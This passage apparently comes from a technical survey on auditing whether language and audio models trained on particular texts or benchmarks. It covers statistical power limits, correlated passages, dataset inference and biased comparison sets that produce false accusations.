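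Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, ask whether a cleverer test could do better. They model each benchmark question as either clean or seen in training. The model's responses to clean questions follow one distribution, P₀, and its responses to seen questions follow another, P₁. A randomly chosen question then follows the mixture

(1 − q) × P₀ + q × P₁

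This assumes that the auditor has clean questions of the same kind, and that training on some questions does not change how the model responds to the others. The second assumption could fail if, for example, training on leaked arithmetic problems makes unleaked ones more predictable.

How well any test can work depends on how different P₀ and P₁ are. Shihab and colleagues measure this with a quantity ρ. For each possible response, take the ratio of its probability under P₁ to its probability under P₀, and subtract 1. Then ρ² is the average square of the result over clean questions. For any test of m independent questions,

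false-positive rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − ½ × √((1 + q²ρ²)ᵐ − 1)

For two bell curves separated by d, ρ² equals e^(d²) − 1, so ρ is close to d when d is small. With an AUC of 0.55, 1,000 questions and a 10% leak, the formula limits power to 36% at a 5% false-positive rate, even if the auditor knows P₀ exactly. This limit is loose, and Shihab and colleagues also derive the best power any test can approach for small leaks in large sets. Here that is about 14%, which simply averaging the scores already achieves. The auditor therefore needs more questions or a more informative score, because a better way of combining the same scores won't help.

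If training left no trace in the responses, ρ would be zero and no number of questions would be enough. The size of the benchmark and the fraction leaked therefore can't determine whether an audit will work without some measurement of the score itself. Shihab and colleagues use what they call efficacy, which is the gap between the average scores of seen and clean questions divided by the standard deviation for clean ones. This is the d used above, and their planning formula is

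m = ((z₁₋α + z₁₋β) / (q × d))²

It has no factor of 2 because it treats the clean average as known. Turned around, it gives the smallest leak an audit can detect with 80% power at a 5% false-positive rate:

| AUC (gap d) | 100 questions | 500 questions | 1,000 questions | 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 (0.10) | Not detectable | Not detectable | 79% | 35% |
| 0.57 (0.25) | 99% | 44% | 31% | 14% |
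| 0.64 (0.50) | 50% | 22% | 16% | 7% |
| 0.76 (1.00) | 25% | 11% | 8% | 3.5% |

### An audit that states its own power

Shihab and colleagues build an audit around this calculation, so that a negative result comes with a statement of what the audit could have detected.

1. Collect questions known to be clean and questions known to be seen, and divide them into three groups without splitting related questions between groups.
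2. Use one group to choose or train the score, including which direction counts as evidence of membership.
3. Use another group to estimate efficacy and the number of questions the audit will need.
4. Check that a classifier reading only the text cannot tell the seen and clean questions apart, that scores are stable from one model run to another and across levels of contamination, and that near-duplicates count as one question.
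5. Test the suspect questions against fresh clean ones from the last group by shuffling the labels 199 times and counting how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one.

They tested this on small models with 70 million to 410 million parameters. For each of 12 combinations of model and corpus, they randomly split 1,400 Wikipedia or news articles in half and continued training the model on one half, with four copies of each article. Nine combinations passed the checks. For a set with 20% members, the planning formula gave sizes of 14 to 72 texts, which should have been enough for 80% power. The measured power was lower in all nine, ranging from 1% to 74%.

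The scores mostly carried over from planning to audit, so Shihab and colleagues suspect that the discrepancy came from the bell-curve approximation, which is poor for small samples, and from a shuffling test whose false-positive rate was below its nominal 5%. They did not test these explanations separately. The prescribed samples were so small because the gaps were 1.7 to 3.5 standard deviations, much larger than in ordinary pre-training. The approximation should be better for the hundreds or thousands of texts that weak scores require, though its error may still matter at 97 texts.

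A planner that simulated the shuffling test worked better than the formula. It drew repeatedly from the known scores to find a sample size that appeared to give 80% power, then checked that size on scores it had not yet used and increased it if necessary. In eight of the nine combinations, it recommended one to two times as many texts as the audit needed, and power was between 78.5% and 92%. It did not recommend a size for the ninth, where the formula's recommendation of 22 texts gave 1% power.

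Shihab and colleagues also tried to certify how much of a set had leaked. Their method divides the suspect set's excess over the clean average by the gap between the seen and clean averages, with margins of error wide enough to hold for any scores between 0 and 1. The resulting lower bound on the leaked share is valid, but it never rose above zero in audits of 512 texts. The seen and clean averages differed by 0.11 to 0.26, so a 10% leak would move the suspect average by at most 0.026, while the margin of error on that average alone was 0.068. Certifying a leak of 10% to 20% would take about 3,500 to 79,000 texts per group.

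The form of the leak also matters. In five paired runs, Shihab and colleagues continued training a 160-million-parameter model with and without questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Four copies of the exact questions and answers raised the gap by 1.01 standard deviations, compared with 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for versions with the words shuffled. The comparison is approximate because the paraphrase runs used fewer questions, but if the differences hold, an auditor would need about twice as many questions to detect a paraphrased leak as an exact one. Training on answers alone had no measurable effect, since the 0.19 gap on those questions was just as large in the matching clean runs.

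### Passages from the same book

All these calculations assume that each text adds independent evidence. The novelist's auditor can cut ten novels into 2,000 passages, but passages by the same author in the same book tend to be similarly easy or hard to predict. If each book supplies k passages whose scores have a correlation of c with each other, the standard correction is

effective number of texts = n / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

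*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the design effect, which adjusts sample size for correlation within groups, to safety prompts written from shared templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 within each template, the effective number of prompts is 29% of the actual number.

Correlation between passages from the same book reduces the evidence much more when books are long. With ten novels of 200 passages each and a correlation of just 0.05, the 2,000 passages provide about as much evidence as 183 independent ones. Dividing the novels into twice as many passages raises that figure only to 191, and further division cannot raise it above 200. With a score whose AUC is 0.55, the auditor needs 392 independent passages for 80% power, so ten novels are not enough.

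Ignoring the correlation also leads to false accusations. If the comparison books have the same structure, an auditor who counts all 2,000 passages as independent will underestimate the standard deviation of the result by a factor of 3.3. A test designed for a 5% false-positive rate would then produce false positives 31% of the time.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to estimate the correct uncertainty from the scores themselves:

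(clustered standard error)² = (ordinary standard error)² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here s is an item's score, s̄ is the overall average, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different items i and j from the same group. If scores in a group tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error rises. For DROP, a benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error roughly tripled, so the questions provide about as much evidence as 1,030 independent ones. Miller was analysing whether models answered correctly, and the correlation between membership scores may differ.

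Puerto and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.528 for single paragraphs and 0.943 for collections of 500 arXiv papers, which contain roughly 3,500 paragraphs. If those paragraphs were independent, pooling them should separate collections almost perfectly. The measured collection AUC is roughly what 500 independent paragraphs would give, or one per paper. Part of the shortfall may come from scores that aren't normally distributed, but it looks much safer to count documents than paragraphs as independent pieces of evidence.

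Estimates of the correlation are unreliable with only a few books. In simulations of grouped questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that only a Bayesian model of the groups gave intervals with the right coverage across different sample sizes. Another option is to shuffle whole books between the suspect and comparison sets, which keeps each book's passages together. But there are only 20 ways to divide six books into two groups of three, so an author with three novels and three comparison novels could never get a p-value below 0.05.

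### Many weak traces or a few strong ones

Averaging the scores works well when a leak shifts every score a little. It can miss a handful of questions that the model has thoroughly memorised, perhaps because people copied them across many websites.

Suppose a model has memorised five questions in a set of 1,000. Non-members' scores follow a standard normal distribution, which the auditor knows exactly, and the memorised questions score 4 standard deviations higher on average. The five questions raise the set's average by 5 × 4 / 1,000, or 0.02, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.032 that the average has from chance alone. The auditor could instead look only at the highest score. Among 1,000 non-members, the highest score exceeds 3.88 about 5% of the time. Each memorised question has a 55% chance of exceeding 3.88, so the chance that at least one of the five does is 98%.

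| What leaked | Power using the average | Power using the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 questions, each shifted by 0.18 | Over 99% | 10% |
| Five questions, each shifted by 4 | 16% | 98% |

The information limit from Shihab and colleagues does not rule out the second kind of detection, because ρ grows very rapidly with the gap d. It is about 0.18 when d is 0.18, but about 3,000 when d is 4. Efficacy at that larger gap is only 4, because it measures how well an average of the scores will perform. An auditor who planned from efficacy alone would wrongly conclude that the leak could not be detected.

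Between these two cases are sets with dozens of moderately high scores, none of them remarkable alone. Higher Criticism, a method that began with the statistician John Tukey, is designed for these. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, retell Tukey's story of a young scientist who runs 250 tests and is delighted that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. The method makes this comparison at every significance level and takes the largest excess. With N p-values sorted from smallest to largest,

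HC = largest value of √N × (i/N − pᵢ) / √(pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ))

where pᵢ is the i-th smallest p-value and i usually runs up to N/2. If the seventh-smallest of 1,000 p-values is 0.002, chance would put about two at or below that level, and the formula gives 3.5. In a version that ignores p-values of 1/1,000 or less, Donoho and Jin's simulations put the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate at 3.17, so this would count as a detection. The auditor doesn't need to know in advance how many questions leaked or how strongly. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, proved that the method reaches the theoretical detection limit for a wide class of distributions, including many that are not bell curves.

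Tests based on extreme scores require the auditor to know accurately how high non-members can score. Without assuming a bell curve, an auditor would need around 20,000 known non-members to estimate the threshold of 3.88 directly. A test based on ranks can use far fewer. If the developer trained on none of 1,000 suspect questions, and the auditor mixes them with 1,000 exchangeable non-members, the five highest scores will all come from the suspect set only 3.1% of the time.

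Evidence from pre-trained models mostly favours averaging scores over looking for extreme individual ones. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) studied five GPT-2 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and found that membership mainly shifted members' scores as a group, so the average gap between members and non-members was a better guide to vulnerability than the tail of the score distribution. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 members among the texts their attack ranked highest, and even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. But they trained on each text only once, whereas a popular benchmark question or the opening of a famous novel may appear hundreds of times in a commercial model's training data.

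The auditor rarely knows which kind of leak to expect, but can run both tests, each at a 2.5% false-positive rate. In the example with five memorised questions, this lowers the power of the highest-score test only from 98% to 96%. Extreme scores also show which questions the auditor should read before accusing anyone, because some questions may simply be easy to predict.

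## Dataset inference

Averaging a score over a collection helps only if the score distinguishes training text from other text, and no single score does this for every kind of text. Dataset inference therefore uses part of the collection to learn which scores are informative, then tests the rest. It was originally designed to detect stolen image classifiers.

### Catching stolen classifiers

A company that sells access to an image classifier can't easily stop a customer from recording the classifier's answers and training a copy on them. In *Dataset Inference*, Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) proposed a way for the company to prove the theft. Training a classifier tends to push each training picture away from the boundaries between classes. The company's private training pictures should therefore lie further from a stolen copy's boundaries than other pictures do.

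An owner who sees only the suspect model's answers can estimate this distance by adding more and more noise to a picture until the answer changes. The owner takes thirty such measurements with different noise and feeds them into a small scoring network that it trained on its own model. It then compares the average scores of private and public pictures with a t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error.

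Ten private images were enough to flag most kinds of stolen model at the 5% level, and fewer than 50 were usually enough at the 1% level. The test could also flag copies whose makers never had the private images and had only used the owner's model to label other images. With ten private images, the p-value for these copies was about 10⁻⁴ on CIFAR-10 but about 0.1 on CIFAR-100. A positive result in this version of the test can therefore mean that a model learned from the data indirectly, through the owner's model.

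### Why the set-level test seemed immune to scale

Maini and colleagues supported the method with two theorems about a linear classifier. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, some numbers that reveal the label, and D numbers that are noise with variance σ². The classifier trains on m examples once each, and its weights on the noise are the sum of those examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

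When the classifier meets a training example again, it multiplies the example's noise partly by itself. This raises its margin, or confidence in the correct label, by Dσ² on average. But noise from all the other examples makes the margin vary with a standard deviation of about σ²√(mD). The gap between members and non-members, in standard deviations, is therefore

d = Dσ² / (σ²√(mD)) = √(D/m)

and it shrinks as the training set grows. The theorems give these probabilities of a correct verdict:

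one example: Φ(√(D / 2m))

whole training set: Φ(√D / (2√2))

With 900 noise dimensions and 50,000 training examples, the formula for one example gives a 0.538 probability of a correct answer (the paper prints 0.526), which falls towards 0.5 as the number of training examples increases. The formula for the whole set does not depend on that number and gives a probability of error of about 10⁻²⁶.

The training-set size drops out because the owner is assumed to test all m examples. Each example's signal shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, while averaging over m examples reduces the noise by the same factor. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, worked out what happens when the owner reveals only k of them. The probability of a correct verdict becomes

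Φ(√(kD/m) / (2√2))

which also falls to one half as the training set grows. If the owner in the example above reveals 50 pictures out of 50,000, it is only 63%. The novelist's auditor is in this position, because the novels are a fixed and tiny part of a corpus that keeps growing. The theorem shows that pooling helps, but it doesn't guarantee that a few hundred passages will be enough for a large language model.

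### Honest models that look stolen

Szyller and colleagues also found that the test could accuse honest developers. In the original experiments, the honest control model had trained on the same public pictures that served as the comparison set. Any effect of that training would have made those pictures look more like members and so made an accusation less likely.

A fairer control randomly divided CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures between an owner and an independent developer, so their models had no training pictures in common. With ten pictures revealed, the test still flagged the independent model as stolen, with an average p-value of about 10⁻⁸. On CIFAR-100, the average was about 10⁻². Revealing more pictures strengthened the false accusation, and neither a larger scoring network nor more data for it solved the problem.

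Szyller and colleagues argue that models trained on similar data have similar boundaries, but this can't fully explain the result. If the private and public pictures had been exchangeable and new to the scoring network, an independently trained model would get a p-value of 10⁻⁸ about once in a hundred million tests. Something other than training must have separated the two groups. CIFAR-10's training and test pictures may differ slightly, or the scoring network may have learned quirks of particular pictures that affect any good classifier.

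The test can also miss real thefts. When Szyller and colleagues trained a model on the stolen pictures while teaching it to resist small alterations, the p-values rose to 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.43 on CIFAR-100. Accuracy also fell, from 92% to 86% on CIFAR-10 and from 73% to 60% on CIFAR-100.

### The novelist's test, stage by stage

*LLM Dataset Inference* adapts the method to language models by replacing the distance to a boundary with membership scores. It needs a comparison set that the developer cannot have seen, and suggests that authors use rejected drafts. For the novelist, the test could go like this:

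1. Take 2,000 passages from the published novels as the suspect set and 2,000 from unpublished drafts as the comparison set. Randomly divide each set into halves, A and B.
2. Compute 52 membership scores for every passage. They include the loss, the zlib score, Min-K% with several values of k, comparisons with altered copies, and comparisons with four small reference models trained on synthetic or freely licensed text. Many of the scores overlap.
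3. Using only the A halves, fit a linear model that predicts 0 for a published passage and 1 for a draft. This gives each score a weight.
4. Apply those weights to the B halves, so that each passage has one combined score. Use a t-test to check whether the published passages average closer to 0 than the drafts do.
5. Repeat with ten different random divisions and combine the ten p-values.

The fitted weights matter because the scores are inconsistent. On the Pile, the AUC of Min-K% ranged from 0.4 to 0.7 across random samples. Comparing texts with synonym-swapped copies worked well on philosophy papers but did worse than chance on biomedical abstracts. A linear model can give the same score a large weight for one kind of text and a small or negative weight for another.

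Labeling the novels as training data before knowing whether they are does not make the test circular. If the model was not trained on them and the two sets are exchangeable, the labels are arbitrary, and any pattern the linear model finds in the A halves is a coincidence that should not recur in the B halves.

Without the division into halves, chance differences between the published passages and the drafts would look like proof that the developer had trained on the published ones. If all 52 scores were independent noise, a least-squares fit would still find a weighting that separated the two sets, and a t-test on the same passages would give a t-value of about √52, or 7. The p-value would typically be below one in a billion, even for a developer who had used neither set. If the scores overlapped so much that they amounted to only ten independent ones, the p-value would still be about 0.001.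 Adding passages wouldn't help, because the spurious t-value depends on the number of scores.

Choosing the weights uses up half of the passages. The benchmark auditor, with 20 private questions, would have ten for fitting 52 weights and ten for the test, far too few for the method to work. That auditor should instead choose one score in advance.

Dividing the sets also doesn't correct for a real difference between drafts and finished prose, since the linear model will learn the difference from the A halves and find it again in the B halves. False accusations can occur even without an obvious mismatch. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, got them from randomly divided posts by a single blogger.

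The published procedure also discards the highest and lowest 2.5% of combined scores before the t-test. This keeps a few odd passages from dominating the result, but it could remove the best evidence. If a model had memorised five passages out of 1,000 and barely learned the others, those five would probably be discarded.

### Results on the Pile

*LLM Dataset Inference* tested the method on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, comparing training and validation texts from 20 subsets of the Pile. With 1,000 texts from each set, the p-value for the largest model was below 0.1 on every subset, and often around 10⁻³⁰. For more than half of the subsets, about 100 texts were enough.

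Detection improved with model size. It was also easier in models trained on the original Pile than in models trained on a deduplicated version, probably because repeated texts leave a stronger trace. A developer that removes duplicates carefully will therefore be harder to audit.

These results are stronger than other work would suggest. By the sample-size reasoning above, a p-value of 10⁻³⁰ from 1,000 texts per side implies a combined score with an AUC of about 0.64. Puerto and colleagues also fitted a linear combination of scores, but their AUC for paragraphs was at most 0.56 on every Pile source they reported for Pythia-6.9B. Zarzecki and colleagues could not reproduce the detection on Common Crawl, where the test gave a p-value of 0.583 for text the smallest model had trained on.

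The larger number of scores may explain part of the discrepancy, since Puerto and colleagues used ten and had no reference models. The training and validation texts may also have differed in some way unrelated to training, though any difference should be small because the Pile was split at random. Running the same comparison on a model that had never trained on the Pile would help settle this. If the test still separated the two sets, training could not be the reason.

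### How much "no false positives" means

*LLM Dataset Inference* tested for false positives by comparing two groups of 500 validation texts from each subset. The model had trained on neither group. All 20 comparisons gave p-values above 0.5, so none produced a false positive.

Twenty trials without an error can't establish a low false-positive rate. A test with a true false-positive rate of 14% would still make no errors in 20 independent trials about 5% of the time, so the result rules out only rates above about 14%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 1% would take 299 trials without an error. The trials were also easy, because both groups came from the same validation set and were exchangeable by design. They would not have exposed a difference between training and validation texts.

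The p-values themselves are oddly high. In an exact test of an innocent model, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 20 independent ones would all exceed 0.5 about once in a million attempts. The explanation is probably the rule that combines the ten random divisions:

combined p = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₀)

Each factor is at most 1, so the product can't exceed any single factor, and the combined p-value can't be smaller than any of the ten. Ten p-values of 0.05 combine to 0.40. Ten equal p-values would each have to be about 0.01 or lower to combine to less than 0.1.

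This makes the rule conservative, which partly makes up for a lax threshold. A threshold of 0.1 would ordinarily let an auditor accuse one innocent developer in ten. Under this rule, the combined value falls below 0.1 only if the ten p-values sum to at most about 0.105. If each p-value is valid, this happens at most about 2% of the time, however closely the ten divisions are related. This protection disappears if the suspect and comparison sets are not exchangeable, because all ten p-values can then be tiny for an innocent developer.

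Even a 2% false positive rate is high for an accusation of copyright infringement, especially if many authors run the test. A threshold of 0.001 would be easier to defend and would reduce power very little where p-values are near 10⁻³⁰.

### From sentences to collections

Puerto and colleagues calculated AUCs from the test statistic. These measure how well the test separates many used collections from many unused ones, which the p-values reported in *LLM Dataset Inference* don't show. Besides paragraphs and collections from Pythia-6.9B's original training data, they tested sentences and whole documents. They also tested a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia after training it further with four passes over a small set of new documents.

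| Unit tested | arXiv papers, original training | Wikipedia, original training | arXiv papers, further training | Wikipedia, further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.501 | 0.507 | 0.498 | 0.498 |
| Paragraph | 0.528 | 0.523 | 0.587 | 0.577 |
| Document | 0.697 | 0.560 | 0.582 | 0.590 |
| 500 documents | 0.943 | 0.844 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

Single sentences were undetectable even after four passes, which suggests it would be hard to tell whether a particular benchmark question leaked. Whole documents were somewhat detectable, especially arXiv papers, which are long enough to provide several paragraphs each. Further training made collections much easier to detect, and 100 Wikipedia documents were then enough for an AUC above 0.9.

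Pooling did not work on every kind of text. For Pythia-6.9B, the AUC for collections was only 0.55 on web pages from Common Crawl and on legal documents, and 0.50 on GitHub code. The AUC for arXiv papers was 0.943, but if the collection scores follow bell curves of equal width, a test with that AUC and a 1% false-positive rate would still miss more than half of the collections that the developer had used.

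The experiments also left out nine Pile subsets with fewer than 3,000 non-member documents, including the three closest to the novelist's case: Books3, BookCorpus2 and Gutenberg. For the sources they kept, Puerto and colleagues built 1,000 overlapping collections by drawing repeatedly from the same documents, so the collections provide less evidence than 1,000 non-overlapping ones would.

They found that the number of known non-members did not affect the AUC, and they suggest that data owners may not need large comparison sets. This conflicts with the fact that a small comparison set limits the precision of a pooled result. The AUC probably didn't change because it depends only on how collections rank against one another. If every collection is compared with the same small set, any error in that set's average affects them all alike and barely changes the ranking. An auditor with one collection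 has no others to rank it against, and the same error could produce a false accusation.

### Music and other sound

Dataset inference is no longer limited to measuring a model's loss on text. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses a set-level comparison of a model's internal activity to look for leaked benchmarks. In *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models*, Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues (2025) tested dataset inference on four open models that generate sound or music. They looked for the smallest number of samples that brought the average p-value down to 0.01 when compared with an equal number of unseen samples.

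| Model | Training data | Best AUC for one sample | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGen | About 4,000 hours of audio | 0.553 | 900 |
| FIGARO | 176,000 music files in MIDI format | 0.517 | 300 |
| AudioLDM2 | 29,500 hours of audio | 0.548 | 300 |
| TANGO | 46,000 clips | 0.705 | 20 |

TANGO was by far the easiest to audit, which Proboszcz and colleagues attribute to its small training set. The result for FIGARO is harder to explain. A score with an AUC of 0.517 should need thousands of samples, so either the combined score was much better than any of its parts or the training and test files differed in some other way.

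Proboszcz and colleagues think that most individual artists would not have enough samples for the larger models, though a record company might. Clips in one of the main training collections last ten seconds, so 900 samples of that length amount to two and a half hours of sound. Many musicians have recorded more than that, so length alone may not be the obstacle. But clips from the same song are not independent, and a musician would therefore need considerably more.

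### When the model returns only text

Computing most of the 52 scores requires the model's loss, which many commercial services don't reveal. *LLM Dataset Inference* suggests that a court or another trusted third party could get access to it. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* examines the model's written answers instead of its loss.

It starts with an experiment on GPT-3.5-Turbo using 15,011 instructions with written answers, which Databricks published after the model's training cutoff. The model's answers closely matched the published ones for 168 of 2,136 classification questions before fine-tuning on this set, and for 869 after three passes over it. For questions about retrieving information, the number rose only from 263 to 290 out of 1,506. Some questions have an obvious answer, so a high number of close matches is not by itself evidence of training.

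The auditor uses the reference models and their fine-tuned copies to estimate how many matches to expect with and without training on the set. The method gave wrong results for only a few models, but it became unreliable when the developer had trained on less than half of the set.

The method doesn't need unpublished drafts because it compares models rather than texts, but the auditor needs models whose developers certainly did not use the suspect set. Any older model will do for instructions published last month, but if the suspect set is a novel that has been on pirate sites for ten years, a suitable model may be as hard to find as a suitable set of drafts.

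## Why the comparison set decides whether a result can be trusted

Dataset inference, like any test that pools scores, detects a difference between two sets of texts. An auditor can attribute that difference to training only if the sets do not differ in any other way, and a larger sample does not guarantee this.

### What exchangeability means

Suppose an auditor has n suspect texts and m comparison texts and computes a membership score for each, N scores in all. The two sets are exchangeable if, for a model trained on neither, reordering the texts leaves the joint distribution of the scores unchanged:

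P(s₁, s₂, …, s_N) = P(s_π(1), s_π(2), …, s_π(N)) for every reordering π

Every way of dividing the N scores into n "suspect" and m "comparison" scores is then equally likely. This makes a label-shuffling test, such as the one in Shihab and colleagues' audit, valid. If the real division is counted along with the shuffled ones, the p-value for an innocent developer is 5% or less in at most 5% of audits. The guarantee holds for any score, however poor, and doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve.

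Papers on these tests usually require texts to be independent and identically distributed (IID), a stronger condition than exchangeability. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, since dealing an ace makes the next card less likely to be an ace.

The units assigned at random must also be the units that the test counts. If an auditor randomly divides ten books into two groups, only whole books are exchangeable, not individual passages, so a valid shuffle has to move whole books.

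### Pooling magnifies bias

Suppose the developer trained on neither set, but the suspect texts are slightly easier to predict, so that their scores look more member-like by δ standard deviations. With n texts in each set, this moves the test statistic by δ × √(n/2). A test designed for a 5% false-positive rate then has an actual rate of

1 − Φ(1.645 − δ × √(n/2))

For a mismatch of 0.1 standard deviations, the rates are:

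| Texts per set | Test designed for 5% | Test designed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17% | 0.9% |
| 400 | 41% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 72% | 20% |
| 5,000 | Over 99% | 97% |

A gap of 0.1 standard deviations corresponds to an AUC of 0.528, which is what Puerto and colleagues measured for arXiv paragraphs that Pythia was trained on. A mismatch too slight for a reader to notice can therefore be as large as the whole effect of training. If the suspect texts are instead harder to predict by the same amount, the mismatch cancels the effect and the test misses the training.

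A stricter threshold only postpones the problem. *Self-Comparison for Dataset-Level Membership Inference in Large (Vision-)Language Models* includes a short proof that any fixed difference between two averages makes the p-value shrink exponentially with sample size. If the averages differ by δ standard deviations and each set has n texts, the natural logarithm of the p-value is roughly −δ²n/4. With δ at 0.1, the p-value falls by a factor of ten for about every 920 texts added to each set. When the paper tested Pythia-12B on web pages and BBC news stories from 2024, all too recent for the model to have trained on, the logarithm of the p-value fell in a nearly straight line as the sample grew. A p-value of 10⁻³⁰ is overwhelming evidence that two sets differ, but it doesn't show what caused the difference.

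### WikiMIA and the classifiers that never query a model

Much of the early evidence that membership scores work on language models came from WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia extracts that Weijia Shi and colleagues released in 2023. Its members come from pages about events before 2017, and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. The training data of a model trained between those dates probably includes the older pages and can't include the newer ones. Min-K% reached an AUC of about 0.7 on WikiMIA with Pythia models.

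*LLM Dataset Inference* tested what Min-K% was detecting by replacing the older pages with Wikipedia articles from the Pile's validation set, which Pythia had not trained on. Both groups were now non-members, so a sound test should have had an AUC of 0.5, but Min-K% again reached about 0.7. When the paper instead compared Wikipedia articles from the Pile's randomly split training and validation sets, the AUC dropped to about 0.5, so Min-K% had mostly been detecting how old an article was.

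Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested "blind" classifiers, which try to identify members without using the model, in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. One extracts every date in a WikiMIA passage and labels the passage a member if none falls in 2023 or later. At a 5% false-positive rate, it identified 52.3% of members, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack. A classifier that only counts words, trained on 80% of the passages and tested on the rest, identified 94.7%. Das and colleagues repeated the comparison on seven more collections, and a blind classifier beat the best published attack on each one. Six of the eight collections are shown below.

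| Collection | Measure | Best attack on a model | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members caught at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (books before and after 2023) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg (old books, added before and after 2019) | Members caught at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | Members caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
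| arXiv, all earlier papers against March 2023 | Members caught at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, February against March 2023 | Members caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Researchers had tried hard to match the two groups in some of these collections. For the Gutenberg books, Meeus, Jain and colleagues kept only titles first published between 1850 and 1910, so that members and non-members had similar publication dates. But Project Gutenberg had added the non-members later, after changing the links in its prefaces from ".htm" to ".html". The words of the books alone still identified 16.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate.

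LAION-MI's non-members were captions machine-translated into English from other languages. Captions were then selected so that, on average, a classifier found it hard to tell members from non-members. The translation model could not produce certain characters, such as a non-breaking space, so any caption containing one had to be a member. Matching the averages left these unusual captions easy to identify, and a test with a low false-positive rate depends on such captions.

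Comparing blind classifiers with attacks isn't quite fair, because the classifiers learn from labelled examples of both groups and most membership scores don't. But whichever scores higher, a high AUC can't show that a model memorised anything if the text alone separates the groups. The results don't rule out memorisation either, and the WikiMIA members may well have left a trace in Pythia that these experiments couldn't isolate.

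### Remedies and what they cost

The survey by Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) counts at least ten new attacks evaluated on WikiMIA or similarly built collections. It then reviews ways to make the comparison fair.

The cleanest comparison set is a random test split that the developer sets aside before training, such as the one in the Pile. On seven of the Pile's sources, a word-counting classifier distinguished training text from test text with an AUC between 0.48 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Meeus and colleagues ran eleven membership scores against Pythia-6.9B on six of those sources after light deduplication. Every AUC was between 0.46 and 0.54, and the newest scores did no better than the oldest.

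A random split still leaves near-copies of training text among the non-members, and removing them can undo the randomisation. Duan and colleagues released a version of the Pile split that excluded non-members sharing more than 20% of their seven-word runs with the training data. Word counts could then separate members from non-members with an AUC of 0.78 for biomedical papers and 0.86 for GitHub code, because the remaining non-members were unusual texts. A milder rule, which removed only texts sharing more than 80% of their 13-word runs, kept the AUC near 0.5 for everything except GitHub, where it was 0.68. An auditor who discards comparison texts because they resemble the training data may create a mismatch that leads to a false accusation.

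Researchers can also plant artificial passages in the training data and keep others from the same generator as non-members. In a test on CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, a score based on a reference model had an AUC of 0.54 for passages planted 10 times, 0.62 for 100 times and 0.70 for 1,000 times. Such passages share little text with anything else, which removes the overlap problem but probably makes them easier to detect than ordinary prose. Another option is to fine-tune a model on a random half of a collection. This takes little compute and gives exact randomisation, but nobody knows how well the results carry over to pre-training.

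None of this helps with a model already trained on undisclosed data. For that case, Meeus and colleagues borrow regression discontinuity from economics, where researchers compare people just above and just below a cutoff such as an income limit. Here the cutoff is the date when the training data ends. For OpenLLaMA, a model with public training data, they compared arXiv papers from February 2023, the last month included, with papers from March. The word-counting AUC was 0.53, compared with 0.69 for an earlier collection with a wider gap in dates, and the membership scores fell to near chance.

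Even a one-month gap changes the terms that appear in papers. Das and colleagues found that papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as February's to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or "iccvfinalcopy", a formatting term from a conference with a March deadline. The method also needs a known cutoff date and many texts on both sides of it. arXiv adds more than 10,000 papers a month, so the biology auditor might have enough texts, but a novelist who publishes a book every two years won't.

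Researchers have also tried selecting members and non-members with similar word patterns, but this removes only the differences they measured. They could instead require an attack to beat the blind classifier. On WikiMIA, that classifier reaches an AUC of 0.99 using word counts, so an attack could hardly beat it even if the model had memorised every page.

### One blogger's posts

Zhao, Maini and colleagues tested whether a single author's work is uniform enough to avoid this problem. They took 1,400 posts by one blogger, all written after the release of the Pile, and shuffled them into training, non-member and comparison groups. They fine-tuned a small Pythia model on the training group for one pass, then ran dataset inference on the non-member group, which the model had never seen.

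| Passages per post | AUC from the text alone | p-value from dataset inference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.520 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.552 | Below 0.001 |
| 15 | 0.532 | Below 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.582 | Below 0.001 |
| 25 | 0.586 | Below 0.001 |

In every row, the test wrongly indicates that the model was trained on the data being tested. The AUCs come from a small neural network trained to tell the two groups apart without using the fine-tuned model.

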